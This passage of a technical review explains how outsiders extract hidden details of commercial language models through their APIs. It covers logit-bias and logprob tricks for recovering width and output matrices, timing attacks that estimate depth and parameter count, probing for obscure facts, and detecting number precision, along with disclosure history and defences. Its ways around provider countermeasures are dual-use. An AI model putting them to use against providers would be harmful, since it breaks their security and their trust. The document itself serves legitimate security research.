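Finlayson and colleagues also found that the API returned different outputs for the same request. They suspected that OpenAI was running several copies of the model on different hardware. Combining logits from different copies would produce a vector that none of them computed, so they left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every call. Biasing other tokens shifts both of their logprobs by the same amount, so the gap between them stays fixed and identifies the copy that answered. These two tokens take up two of the k visible places, and the calls are split among n copies, so a full output takes about nV/(k − 2) calls, or about 133,000 with four copies and top-5 logprobs.

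### Disclosure and the providers' response

Carlini and colleagues discovered the weakness in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised that it would work on commercial APIs. They built a working attack in November. In December they notified every provider they knew to be vulnerable and several others, then waited a standard 90 days before publishing. Most of them worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, so the providers they notified included their own employers. They tested only the five OpenAI models for which they had advance permission.

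Carlini and colleagues argue that malicious users would probably have found the weakness even without their disclosure. Other researchers' work supports this. Morris and colleagues had already published a way to recover full outputs with logit bias in 2023, and Finlayson and colleagues collected their gpt-3.5-turbo outputs in February 2024, only weeks before OpenAI changed its API.

Google changed its API after the 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Carlini and colleagues describe both changes as limits on using logit bias and logprobs in the same query. OpenAI began reporting logprobs from before the bias was applied. Anthropic's models were not vulnerable because Anthropic had never offered logit bias.

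OpenAI's change also affected developers who had no interest in the model's weights. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now* had been adding 100 to the logits of a few tokens so that the top logprobs would cover only those tokens, and asked for a workaround. Restricting the logprobs this way makes it easy to see how a model divides its probability among the answers to a multiple-choice question. According to a user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, the API was by then returning up to 20 logprobs instead of five, which helps only if all the answers are among the 20 most likely tokens.

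Support for logit bias and logprobs now differs by model, according to OpenAI's API reference. In 2025, Microsoft's documentation for OpenAI models on Azure listed both as unsupported for reasoning models. The API vendor EvoLink reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, rejects requests for logprobs. In the forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a user found by trial and error that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not logprobs. If the biases work as documented, that model offered the kind of access for which Carlini and colleagues designed the 3.7-query method.

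### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias, but developers use it to ban unwanted tokens, keep output to a fixed format and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without logit bias, although Ellis and colleagues later designed an attack that recovers the model's width using only single logprobs.

Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of banned tokens, which would keep some of its uses and, they say, still prevent the attack. Whether this prevents the attack depends on how long the list can be. If the API computes the top five tokens after applying the bans, a user can keep the reference token, ban the next four, read off the four after those, and continue down the ranking. To prevent this, the provider would have to keep the list much shorter than d.

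Forbidding logit bias and logprobs in the same query restricts users less, because each option still works by itself. It makes the attack more expensive without preventing it, and Finlayson and colleagues point out that a published image would make the attack cheaper again. OpenAI's version reports logprobs from before the bias. If it also reports the original logprob of whatever token it emits, a user can force the model to emit any token with a bias of 100 and read its logprob, at one query per logit, so the provider has to hide the emitted token's logprob as well.

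Adding noise to the logits makes reconstruction less accurate, but it also gives ordinary users less accurate probabilities. The noise has to stay the same when a user repeats a prompt, or averaging would remove it. The rounding errors in compressed models are too small to replace added noise. Carlini and colleagues reduced the weights of LLaMA 7B from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, and each time they recovered the same width from the same number of queries.

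A provider could instead limit the number of biased queries per prompt, so that nobody learns as many as d logits for any one prompt. This would barely affect ordinary users, few of whom send hundreds of differently biased versions of the same prompt. Hiding a width of 4,096 from users who see five logprobs per query would require a limit of about 800 queries. A limit calculated from the width would reveal the width, so the provider would have to choose it independently. The provider would also have to track prompts across all accounts to stop people from dividing the queries among several, which creates a privacy risk for all users.

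The provider can also make the model look wider than it is by adding columns to W, perpendicular to the real ones, and feeding them random numbers small enough to have almost no effect on the predictions. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. This disguises the width but does not stop anyone from reconstructing logits. As with other noise, the random numbers would have to be fixed for each prompt.

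The most thorough option is to change the model itself. Carlini and colleagues propose splitting the output layer in two, with a nonlinear function between the parts and an intermediate vector longer than the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the second part alone would need more than 10 billion weights, about 24 times as many as an ordinary output matrix with a width of 4,096. Finlayson and colleagues point to existing designs without a softmax bottleneck, including models that read and write single bytes and so have a very small vocabulary. The provider would have to train a new model. Either change would protect the width and the matrix, but users could still reconstruct the logits if the API kept both options.

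### Is the exposure harmful?

Carlini and colleagues treat the leak as a security vulnerability, though they see no immediate practical consequences of learning the output layer. They doubt that their method could extend to the whole model, because it fails at the first nonlinear step. They are more concerned about the precedent, since nobody had previously extracted precise information about a deployed transformer's parameters, and two seemingly harmless API options made it possible. They expect more practical attacks to follow.

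Finlayson and colleagues would rather providers kept the exposure as a feature. A model's image changes when its output matrix changes, so customers could use it to detect some unannounced updates. They could also catch a provider selling access to an open model in violation of its licence, although the provider could avoid detection by fine-tuning the model slightly. Finlayson and colleagues also argue that knowing the width would not help a competitor recover the output matrix's exact parameters or improve its own model. Full outputs are useful for training a copy, but the researchers regard that as an existing threat that their methods only make more efficient.

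Collecting outputs in bulk becomes about 24 times more efficient, and this is the most plausible way the leak could harm a provider. Neither group tested whether a copy trained on reconstructed logits would be better than one trained on the model's ordinary text. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether their attack is any more dangerous than this kind of copying.

The case for accountability is weaker in practice because customers can run these checks only while the provider allows them, and a provider with something to hide has the most reason to stop them. Even an honest provider cannot let the public check the model's image and also keep the width secret, since anyone who has the image can count its dimensions. To keep it secret, the provider would have to limit the checks to auditors who agree to withhold the number, as Carlini and colleagues did for gpt-3.5-turbo.

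## Estimating depth, parameter count and numerical precision

An outsider can recover a model's width and normalisation type from its full logits, but not its depth or total parameter count. Reconstructing the full logits also requires logit bias, which OpenAI and Google have restricted. NightVision, an attack by Ellis and colleagues, needs only the logprob of each generated token and the response time. It estimates width from the logprobs, then uses the width and timing to estimate depth and parameter count.

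### Collecting a common set of tokens

To measure the width, an outsider needs a matrix in which every prompt has a logprob for every token. An API that returns one logprob per generated token gives logprobs only for the tokens the model generates. NightVision therefore samples each prompt many times and keeps the tokens that appear under every prompt, which Ellis and colleagues call the common set. The matrix needs at least d such tokens and at least d prompts.

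In the toy model, suppose the user sees A, B and C under one prompt, A, C and D under a second, and all four tokens under a third. Only A and C are common to all three prompts, but dropping the second prompt leaves A, B and C in common. NightVision makes the same kind of trade between prompts and tokens on a large scale. It starts with a table of prompts against tokens and repeatedly deletes the row or column with the highest share of missing entries, until no entries are missing.

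Ellis and colleagues look for prompts that spread the next-token probability widely, because with most prompts the model would keep generating the same few tokens, which makes them useless for this. They start with five random characters from groups such as Latin, Arabic, Braille and emoji, then change one character at a time and keep the changes that lower the probability of the most likely token. They also set the temperature to 2, which reduced the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68 to 14 per cent for one such prompt, and from 95 to 34 per cent for a more predictable one.

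Even with good prompts, the sampling takes an enormous number of calls. If the model generated all V tokens with equal probability, the expected number of tokens to appear under all D prompts after N samples of each would be

$$V\left(1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{V}\right)^N\right)^D.$$

Ellis and colleagues used 20,000 prompts. For a LLaMA-3 model with a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and a width of 4,096, the formula gives about 1.1 million samples per prompt, or 22 billion calls in total. Deleting prompts lowers the total, but real distributions are less even than the formula assumes, which raises it.

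### Finding the width in a smooth spectrum

The singular values of a common-set matrix decline smoothly, unlike those of full logits, so the largest-ratio rule doesn't work. Ellis and colleagues instead look for a bend in the curve. They replace each squared singular value, λ, with arctan(λ), which flattens the large values into a plateau near π/2 and leaves the small ones almost unchanged.

The slope of the new curve gives lower and upper limits for the width. The estimate is the position of the sharpest bend between those limits, rounded up to a multiple of 128. For OLMo-3 7B, an open model with a width of 4,096, the limits were 3,585 and 4,730, and the bend was within a few positions of the true width.

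The result depends on the scale of the data, because arctan levels off only when λ is well above 1. Larger matrices have larger values of λ, and the rounding errors in the tail depend on the model's number format. Ellis and colleagues tuned the detector on seven development models and collected all their logprobs in bfloat16, so a service using another format might need different settings.

### Depth from response time

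A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then generates its answer one token at a time. NightVision sends long prompts and requests a single token, so that prefill takes up nearly all of the response time.

In each layer, attention compares every token in the prompt with the ones before it. For a prompt of ℓ tokens, this takes an amount of work proportional to ℓ²d. The layer's other matrix multiplications take work proportional to ℓd², so attention dominates once the prompt is long enough. The response time is then approximately

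$$T = \beta L \ell^2 d + \alpha,$$

where β depends mainly on the hardware and software, and α is a fixed overhead.

The user estimates β and α by timing open models whose width and depth are public. Suppose lengthening a prompt from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens adds 1 second for a reference model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and 1.25 seconds for the target model. The overhead cancels out of each difference, so the target's L × d must be 1.25 times the reference model's, or 163,840. If the target's width is also 4,096, it has 40 layers.

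The prompts have to be very long. According to Ellis and colleagues' formula, attention in LLaMA-3 8B requires more computation than the rest of the model only above about 16,000 tokens. Two of IBM's Granite 3.0 models accept no more than 4,096 tokens, and the depth estimates for both were far off.

Some layers in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 models replace attention with an operation whose compute grows in proportion to ℓ instead of ℓ². The models' response times therefore follow a line with a different slope, and a user who applied the usual β would underestimate the number of layers.

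The user also has to allow for the provider's hardware. Ellis and colleagues tested this by using a single conversion factor to transfer their measurements between two types of Nvidia chip, and the average error stayed at about 50 per cent. They needed timings of several models on both chips to calculate the factor, so someone studying a commercial service would need to time other models that run on the same hardware as the target.

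### From width and depth to a parameter count

Ellis and colleagues calculate the parameter count P by assuming that the target has the same layout as Meta's LLaMA-3 models:

$$P = 2Vd + L\,(2 + 2r + 3f)\,d^2 + (2L + 1)\,d.$$

Here r is the number of key-value sets per attention head, and f is the inner width of the MLP divided by d. The first term counts the embedding and output matrices. In the brackets, the 2 stands for the query and output matrices of the attention block, 2r for its key and value matrices, and 3f for the three MLP matrices. The last term counts the learned factors in the normalisation steps.

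For LLaMA-3 8B, V = 128,256, d = 4,096, L = 32, r = 1/4 and f = 3.5, so the brackets come to 2 + 0.5 + 10.5 = 13. The three terms are

$$2 \times 128{,}256 \times 4{,}096 = 1{,}050{,}673{,}152,$$
$$32 \times 13 \times 4{,}096^2 = 6{,}979{,}321{,}856,$$
$$65 \times 4{,}096 = 266{,}240,$$

which add up to about 8.03 billion parameters. The layers account for 87 per cent of this.

An error in the width affects both of the other estimates. Timing gives only the product L × d, so a width that is too low makes the depth too high. If the timing is perfect but the width estimate is 3,072, a quarter below the true value, the depth estimate is 131,072 / 3,072 = 42.7, or 43 layers. The formula then gives 6.06 billion parameters, which is also about a quarter too low. The two errors partly offset each other. With the correct depth of 32 and the same wrong width, the result would be only 4.7 billion,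 because the main term contains d². Timing errors have no such offset, so overestimating the depth by half would raise the total by about 43 per cent.

The formula also has no term for the number of experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. With its true width and depth and the LLaMA-3 ratios, the formula gives 3.2 billion parameters, so an outsider who didn't know about the experts would underestimate the model's total of 30.5 billion by a factor of more than nine.

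### NightVision's results on open models

Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on 32 open models with 135 million to 30 billion parameters. They report several averages, which cover different sets of models and are based on different assumptions about the width.

| Test | Mean error in width | Mean error in depth | Mean error in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width only, all 32 models | 23% | – | – |
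| Timing with the true width, models above 3 billion parameters | – | about 53% | about 53% |
| Whole attack, models from 4 to 30 billion parameters | about 40% | about 25% | about 65% |

The width estimate was exactly right for four of the 32 models and within 10 per cent for 12. The average error was higher in the test of the whole attack, probably because that test left out the small models, which tend to be narrow and so need a smaller common set.

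This may also explain why the average width error for mixture-of-experts models was only 9 per cent. None of those tested was wider than 2,048, while many of the other models had a width of 4,096. Ellis and colleagues instead suggest that sending each token through a few experts makes the width easier to detect.

Surprisingly, depth estimates were more accurate in the test of the whole attack than in the test that used the true width. This could be because the averages cover different models. Underestimating the width raises the depth estimate, so it could also have offset a timing error that lowered it.

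For a model with 32 layers, an error of 53 per cent means an estimate of about 15 or 49. Some individual results were much better. For Qwen2.5-7B, the depth was off by 16 per cent and the parameter count by 14 per cent. For models with fewer than 3 billion parameters, errors in both were often above 100 per cent, because attention takes up too little of a small model's response time.

The width estimate failed on Llama-3.1-8B even after a million samples per prompt. The detector's limits were 1,655 and 3,077, both well below the true width of 4,096. Ellis and colleagues think the common set was still too small to reveal all the directions in which the logits vary. In that case the result is only a lower bound. Someone who didn't know the true width could at least check whether the estimate was still rising as they collected more samples.

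More samples would be expensive. NightVision uses between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, and the median of about 4 × 10¹¹ would cost $400,000 at $1 per million tokens. Nearly all of these tokens go towards measuring the width, since the timing measurements take only 10 million. To bring the width error below 30 per cent, NightVision needed 12 to 190 times as many tokens as Carlini and colleagues' logit-bias method.

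Ellis and colleagues tested NightVision on open models hosted on their own hardware, not on a commercial service. They sent timing requests one at a time and used some information that an outsider would lack. They assumed that the vocabulary size was known, took the ratios r and f from published configurations when available, and used each model's configuration to choose the prompt lengths. A commercial service handles many users' requests together and adds network delays, which would make the timing noisier. A provider would also probably notice billions of requests made up of random characters.

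### Estimating size from obscure facts

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates parameter counts from text alone. The year a small town was founded can't be deduced, so a model that answers correctly must have stored it in its parameters. Earlier experiments suggest that models store two to four bits of this kind of knowledge per parameter. A model that correctly answers more questions about obscure facts should therefore have more parameters.

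The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty. They range from the capital of Norway at the easiest level, to when the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded at the fifth, to which country contains Tadekho Hill at the hardest. About a quarter of the questions require naming a computer scientist's research field and a paper, system, institution or co-author connected with their work. The right field alone earns half a mark. Li set the levels by checking which of six increasingly capable models could answer each question, and later removed 89 questions that were ambiguous or had an incorrect reference answer.

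Li then tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

$$A = 0.159 \log_{10} N + c,$$

where A is the score, N is the number of parameters and c is a constant. A tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li reads the line in reverse, which magnifies small differences. One percentage point changes the size estimate by about 16 per cent, and eight points change it by a factor of three.

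Among mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67 per cent of the variation in scores, while the parameters active for each token explained 41 per cent. The test therefore seems to measure total parameters, which NightVision's formula does not capture when the number of experts is unknown. It also seems to stay valid as training methods improve, since newer open models scored about the same as older ones of equal size. By contrast, scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, rose by about two points a month at a fixed size.

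To check accuracy, Li left out one open model at a time and predicted its size from the others. Half of the predictions were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, and 72 per cent were within a factor of two. The 90 per cent prediction band extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction. The estimate is 4.7 trillion parameters for GPT-5.5 (band 1.5 to 15.1 trillion) and 3.5 trillion for Claude Fable 5 (band 1.1 to 11.2 trillion). The method can't determine which is larger. Both estimates also exceed the size of the largest open model, in a range where Li had very little data to fix the slope.

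The scoring rule adds further uncertainty. An earlier version of the paper deducted marks for wrong answers and estimated that GPT-5.5 had 9.7 trillion parameters, about twice the current figure. Sturb and LawrenceC (*Sanity-checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, 2026) found that the code did not score the difficulty levels as the paper described, and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on the size of the deduction. Their corrections lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 Pro from 10.3 trillion to 1.5 trillion parameters.

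Li responded by dropping the deduction, which puts GPT-5.5 Pro at 5.3 trillion parameters. The open models provide little basis for choosing between the rules, because changing the deduction altered the share of variation the line explains by at most three percentage points. The same changes moved the estimates for some vendors' models by a factor of two or three. The prediction bands leave out this uncertainty because they assume one rule is correct.

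Without a deduction for wrong answers, they and refusals both score zero, so a model that refuses when it is unsure appears smaller. The method estimated Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 at 1.3 trillion, 538 billion and 236 billion parameters, respectively. Li attributes the decline to more frequent refusals and treats the estimates for such models as lower bounds. But the method can also overestimate, as it did when it put Nvidia's Nemotron-70B at 490 billion parameters, seven times its true size.

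The score also depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, which corresponds to a twelvefold difference in size on Li's line, even though the parameters are the same. This was the largest gain among 30 pairs of results, and the average gain was 2.3 points. For the closed models, Li reports whichever variant scored higher.

Training data could also bias the estimates. One reader commented on Sturb and LawrenceC's post that developers may see little commercial value in training on very obscure facts. If so, the method would increasingly underestimate the parameter counts of new models. For now, it can usually distinguish a model with 100 billion parameters from one with several trillion, as long as neither refuses to answer much more often than the open models used to fit the line.

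Wrong answers can also reveal which models are related. Models from different vendors rarely give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro gave the same answer to 56 per cent of the hard questions that both got wrong, which suggests that they share weights and therefore a configuration. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 matched on less than 10 per cent. Li treats such comparisons as suggestive because many rest on only a few dozen questions.

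### Number format from 20 logprobs

Rounding errors make a model's width harder to measure, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues use them in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (2026) to identify the number format in which the model stores its logits. Formats differ in the spacing between the numbers they can represent. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring numbers in bfloat16 (BF16) are 1/64 apart, while the spacing in the 32-bit format FP32 is 65,536 times smaller.

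A service that computes logits in BF16 usually converts them to FP32 before it subtracts the softmax constant. The resulting logprobs no longer look like BF16 numbers, but the service subtracts the same constant from every logit at a given position. If adding one constant to all the logprobs from that position turns them back into BF16 numbers, the logits were almost certainly in BF16 or a coarser format.

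The authors' online write-up, *precision extraction*, gives an example with five logprobs:

| Logprob | After adding 3.137399 |
|---|---|
| −1.012399 | 2.125 |
| −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| −2.828806 | 0.308594 |
| −3.793649 | −0.65625 |
| −4.059275 | −0.921875 |

All five results are BF16 numbers, apart from tiny rounding errors. To find a constant that produces such results, the user starts with the first logprob. Its logit must be one of the 65,536 possible BF16 values, and each value implies one candidate for the constant. The user adds each candidate to the other logprobs and discards it if any result is not a BF16 number, allowing for rounding.

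The search takes milliseconds. It tries the coarsest 8-bit formats first, then finer ones, and returns FP32 if none fits. With 20 logprobs, a coincidental match is very unlikely, because a BF16 number has about a 1 in 32 chance of also being a valid number in the coarsest 8-bit format.

The search doesn't always recover the absolute logits. Adding another 1/64 to the constant in the example gives five different BF16 numbers that fit just as well. More logprobs would rule out some constants, but identifying the format requires only one constant that works.

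Zhang, Rando and colleagues first tested the method on an open model whose logits they had rounded to known formats. The method mistook one 8-bit format for another, coarser one in 11 per cent of cases. They then ran 100 prompts on each of ten commercial models.

| Format found | Share of prompts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 100% | Both Gemini 2.0 models (Flash and Flash-Lite), GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo |
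| BF16 | 100% | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini |
| BF16 | 98% | GPT-4.1 nano |
| BF16 | 97% | GPT-4o |

The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results, because FP32 is the default when no other format fits. Any 32-bit arithmetic on the logits before the softmax, including a cap like the one in Gemma 2, would make logits from a coarser format look like FP32. GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 may therefore have produced their logits in a coarser format and then processed them in FP32. The method identifies only the format of the logits, and a model can use other formats for its weights and layers.

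The method needs several logprobs from the same computation, so it doesn't work on the restricted interfaces that Ellis and colleagues designed NightVision for. Repeating a prompt would reveal more tokens, but small differences between runs could change the constant. A provider can also block the method by adding a little random noise to the logprobs. If an interface returns enough logprobs, customers could use the method to detect some unannounced changes in how a provider runs a model.

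### Open weights without a configuration file

Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can read much of its configuration directly. Models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, normally come with a config.json file that lists settings such as the width, depth and number of heads. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* that Hugging Face's software uses this file to build an empty network before loading the weights. Loading usually fails without the file.

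The weights are named arrays of numbers, called tensors, whose shapes reveal many of the missing settings. The shape of the output matrix gives V and d, the shapes of the MLP matrices give the inner width, and the number of repeated layers gives L. The data type shows the precision of the stored weights, although someone may have converted them after training.

The matrix shapes do not show how attention is split into heads. Files usually store the query matrices of all the heads as one matrix, which has 2,048 rows whether the model has 16 heads of length 128 or 32 heads of length 64. In Ellis and colleagues' list of configurations, the open models OLMo-2-1B and SmolLM2-1.7B both have a width of 2,048, an inner MLP width of 8,192 and separate keys and values for every head. Their main matrices therefore have the same shapes in every layer, but OLMo has 16 heads and SmolLM has 32.

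If attention heads share keys and values, the shapes of the query and key matrices show how many heads share each set, but not how many heads there are. LLaMA-3 8B's query matrix has 4,096 rows and its key matrix has 1,024, so four heads share each set of keys. These shapes fit both 32 heads with eight sets and 16 heads with four.

Other settings, such as the nonlinear function in the MLP and the value of a logit cap, don't affect the shapes. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, you can tell from the tensors that each layer has 64 experts, but not that each token uses eight of them.

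Someone with the weights can test guesses about the model's configuration by running it on ordinary text. Only a few head counts are plausible for a given width, and a wrong one should make the predictions much worse. Small numerical settings are harder to recover this way. For example, normalisation uses a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and a slightly wrong value would hardly change the output.

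Ajibode and colleagues trained classifiers to predict missing metadata for models on Hugging Face, where more than half of the licence and reuse-method fields are empty. The reuse method records how someone made a model from earlier ones, for example by fine-tuning or merging them. The classifiers predict these two fields and three others from a model's tags and the names of the settings in its configuration file. In a study of 317,133 models, they identified the model type with 97.7 per cent accuracy and the intended task with 91.3 per cent.

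This doesn't help when the configuration file itself is missing, because the classifiers need the names of its settings. They also don't use the settings' values, so they can't predict how many heads a model has. If the model's page lists its base model, it's simpler to try the base model's configuration file, since fine-tuning normally leaves the architecture unchanged.

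## Recovering the output matrix up to a change of basis

The logits that reveal a model's width also contain most of the information in its output matrix W. An outsider can recover W with a singular value decomposition, but only as WG, where G is an unknown invertible matrix.

### From logits to WG

As before, Q is the matrix whose n columns are full logit vectors for different prompts, so that Q = WH. The singular value decomposition writes Q as a product of three matrices:

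$$Q = U\Sigma R^{\top}.$$

Here Σ is a diagonal matrix that holds the d large singular values. U has V rows, R has n rows, and each has d columns that are perpendicular to one another and have length one. It follows that $R^{\top}R$ is the identity matrix, so multiplying both sides by R gives

$$U\Sigma = QR = W(HR) = WG, \qquad \text{with } G = HR.$$

The outsider can compute UΣ from Q alone. This product equals WG, where G is an unknown d × d matrix that must be invertible because UΣ has rank d. With logprobs instead of logits, the same steps on the centred vectors give the centred version of W, again multiplied by an unknown G.

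Any d linearly independent logit vectors, placed side by side, form a matrix of this kind. In the toy model, the logit vectors (2, 1, 3, 1) and (1, 3, 4, −2) form a matrix with rows (2, 1), (1, 3), (3, 4) and (1, −2), which equals W times the matrix whose columns are the two hidden states. Carlini and colleagues use the decomposition because it combines more than d outputs, which makes the result more precise.

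A different set of prompts would give a different G. Suppose G has rows (2, 0) and (1, 1). Then

$$WG = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 3 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse of G turns the state (2, 1) into (1, 0). Multiplying WG by (1, 0) gives the first column of WG, (2, 1, 3, 1), so the logits are the same as before.

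In LLaMA 7B, W has 131 million entries and G, the unknown part, has 16.8 million, about 13 per cent as many.

### Why the outputs cannot determine W

More prompts would not reveal G, because two transformers with different output matrices can produce the same logits for every prompt. Carlini and colleagues prove this by rewriting one model as another. In a model without normalisation, the rewriting takes three changes:

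- Replace the output matrix W with WG.
- Multiply everything that enters the residual stream by $G^{-1}$. This means changing the token embeddings and the last matrix of every attention head and MLP.
- Replace every matrix M that reads from the stream with MG.

The stream now holds $G^{-1}x$ wherever it used to hold $x$. Each reading matrix computes $MG\,G^{-1}x = Mx$, so every attention head and MLP does the same calculation as before. At the end, the model computes $WG\,G^{-1}h = Wh$, so nobody could tell the two models apart from their outputs, even though their weights differ.

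Normalisation rules out most of these rewritings. RMSNorm divides a vector by an amount proportional to its length, and a general $G$ changes some lengths more than others. In the toy example, $G^{-1}$ multiplies the length of the state (2, 1) by 0.45, from 2.24 to 1, and the length of (1, 3) by 0.81, from 3.16 to 2.55. If the model normalised these states, it would rescale them by different amounts, so the rewritten model's logits would no longer match the original's.

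The rewriting still works if the matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it preserves lengths, as rotations and reflections do. Rotating a vector and then normalising it gives the same result as normalising it and then rotating it, so a rotated model can still produce identical outputs. The reading matrices can also absorb the learned factors in each normalisation step.

An orthogonal d × d matrix has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, compared with d² for a general one. At a width of 4,096, normalisation therefore reduces the number of unknowns from 16.8 million to 8.4 million. LayerNorm removes another d − 1, because only some rotations are compatible with subtracting the average.

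An outsider also can't separate W from the learned factors in the final normalisation, because the outputs depend only on their product. In models with such factors, the outsider recovers this product, up to a change of basis.

### How closely the recovered matrices matched

To score a recovered matrix, Carlini and colleagues first found the change of basis that brought it closest to the true W. This is a least-squares problem that splits into d smaller ones, each with V equations and d unknowns. They then computed the root mean square (RMS) difference between the entries of the aligned matrix and W.

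| Model | RMS error |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.0006 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.00003 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 0.00005 |
| OpenAI ada | 0.0005 |
| OpenAI babbage | 0.0007 |

For comparison, the paper gives 0.02 as the difference between the true weights and those of a randomly initialised model. It describes this as 100 to 500 times the error of its reconstructions, but in its table the ratio ranges from about 30 for babbage to nearly 700 for Pythia-1.4B. The errors are also not adjusted for the size of each model's weights, so a model with larger weights could show a larger error for an equally good match.

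The alignment step cannot explain such small errors. For LLaMA 7B, it fits each column of 32,000 entries with 4,096 adjustable numbers, so aligning a random matrix this way would reduce its error by only about 7 per cent.

The score requires the true W, so an outsider could not compute it alone. Carlini and colleagues worked with OpenAI to check the results for ada and babbage. Without OpenAI's help, an outsider could still check that new logit vectors are weighted sums of the recovered columns, which would confirm the subspace but not the individual weights.

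Carlini and colleagues chose not to extract the matrices of babbage-002 and the two gpt-3.5-turbo models, to protect the weights. They estimated that doing so would have cost $12, $2,000 and $8,000. They write in one passage that the full extraction worked on all five OpenAI models, but their table of results marks these three as not attempted. The evidence on commercial models therefore comes from two small ones, although the method does not depend on size.

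### Fitting the ellipsoid

Normalisation should make it possible to recover W up to a rotation, but the singular value decomposition does not take it into account. RMSNorm gives every vector the same length before it applies the learned factors, so the vectors all lie on a sphere. The learned factors and W then stretch this sphere into an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse, and all the model's logit vectors lie on its surface.

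Suppose the toy model had a normalisation step that made $h_1^2 + h_2^2 = 2$ for every prompt. If a and c are the logits of tokens A and C, then $a = h_1$ and $c = h_1 + h_2$, so

$$a^2 + (c-a)^2 = 2a^2 - 2ac + c^2 = 2.$$

On a graph of a against c, this equation is a tilted ellipse. The vector (2, 1, 3, 1) satisfies the toy model's linear rules, but it makes the left-hand side of the equation 5 instead of 2, so a normalised version of the model could never produce it.

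An outsider can find the coefficients of such an equation from the outputs, because each output gives one linear equation in those coefficients. An ellipsoid in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 coefficients if its centre is also unknown, which is 5 for the toy model and about 8.4 million for a width of 4,096.

The outsider then looks for a matrix that turns the ellipsoid back into a sphere. In the toy model, the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (−1, 1) turns (a, c) into (a, c − a), which lies on a circle. Its inverse has rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are the rows for A and C in W. Rotating a circle leaves it unchanged, so any rotation of the matrix would also work, and the outsider can recover W only up to an orthogonal matrix. In a real model, the outsider fits the ellipsoid to d of the logits and uses the linear relations between tokens to compute the remaining rows.

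Carlini and colleagues tested this on Pythia-14M but considered it too expensive for large commercial models. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) reports that the earlier fitting method sometimes failed on small models. The small constant used in normalisation in practice leaves the vectors slightly inside the sphere, so a simple linear fit can return a surface that isn't an ellipsoid.

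"Reverse Engineering Transformers from Their Outputs" tests a method that allows only ellipsoids as solutions, using a model with 1 million parameters and a width of 64. The recovered stretch, rotation and offset closely matched the true ones, although the method slightly underestimated the stretch. More outputs generally improved the match, but with diminishing returns. Short vectors should be less of a problem in larger models. Some vectors in this small model were about 1 per cent too short, while those in Llama 3 8B were within about 0.002 per cent of the correct length.

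In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues suggested another way to recover W up to a rotation, by assuming that all its rows have the same length. Even if this were true, it would not provide enough information. Pythia-70M's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives about 50,000 equations, but its width of 512 leaves 131,328 unknowns.

### The cost at production scale

The number of outputs needed to fit the ellipsoid grows with the square of the width, and the computing time grows with the sixth power. Finlayson and colleagues calculated the cost of the queries using OpenAI's September 2025 prices. They estimated computing times by running their method on 64 processors for widths from 8 to 256 and extrapolating.

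| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Query cost | Estimated computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| Llama 8B | 4,096 | 8.4 million | – | 254 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | at most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million | 16,167 years |

The $16.5 million figure assumes that the Llama model costs as much to query as GPT-4 Turbo.

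Finlayson and colleagues caution that the times are only meant to give an intuition, and the figures do not follow the sixth-power rule very closely. If fitting takes 254 years at a width of 4,096, it should take about eight months at 1,536 under the rule, but the figure given is four years.

The times also depend heavily on the hardware. Solving 8.4 million linear equations directly takes about 4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. An exascale supercomputer, which performs 10¹⁸ operations a second, could do this in minutes if it could store the roughly 560 terabytes of coefficients. This method might not work in practice, because it doesn't guarantee an ellipsoid and would need very accurate outputs. But a government or a large company may be able to do the computation in far less than 254 years.

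### Identifying a model by its image

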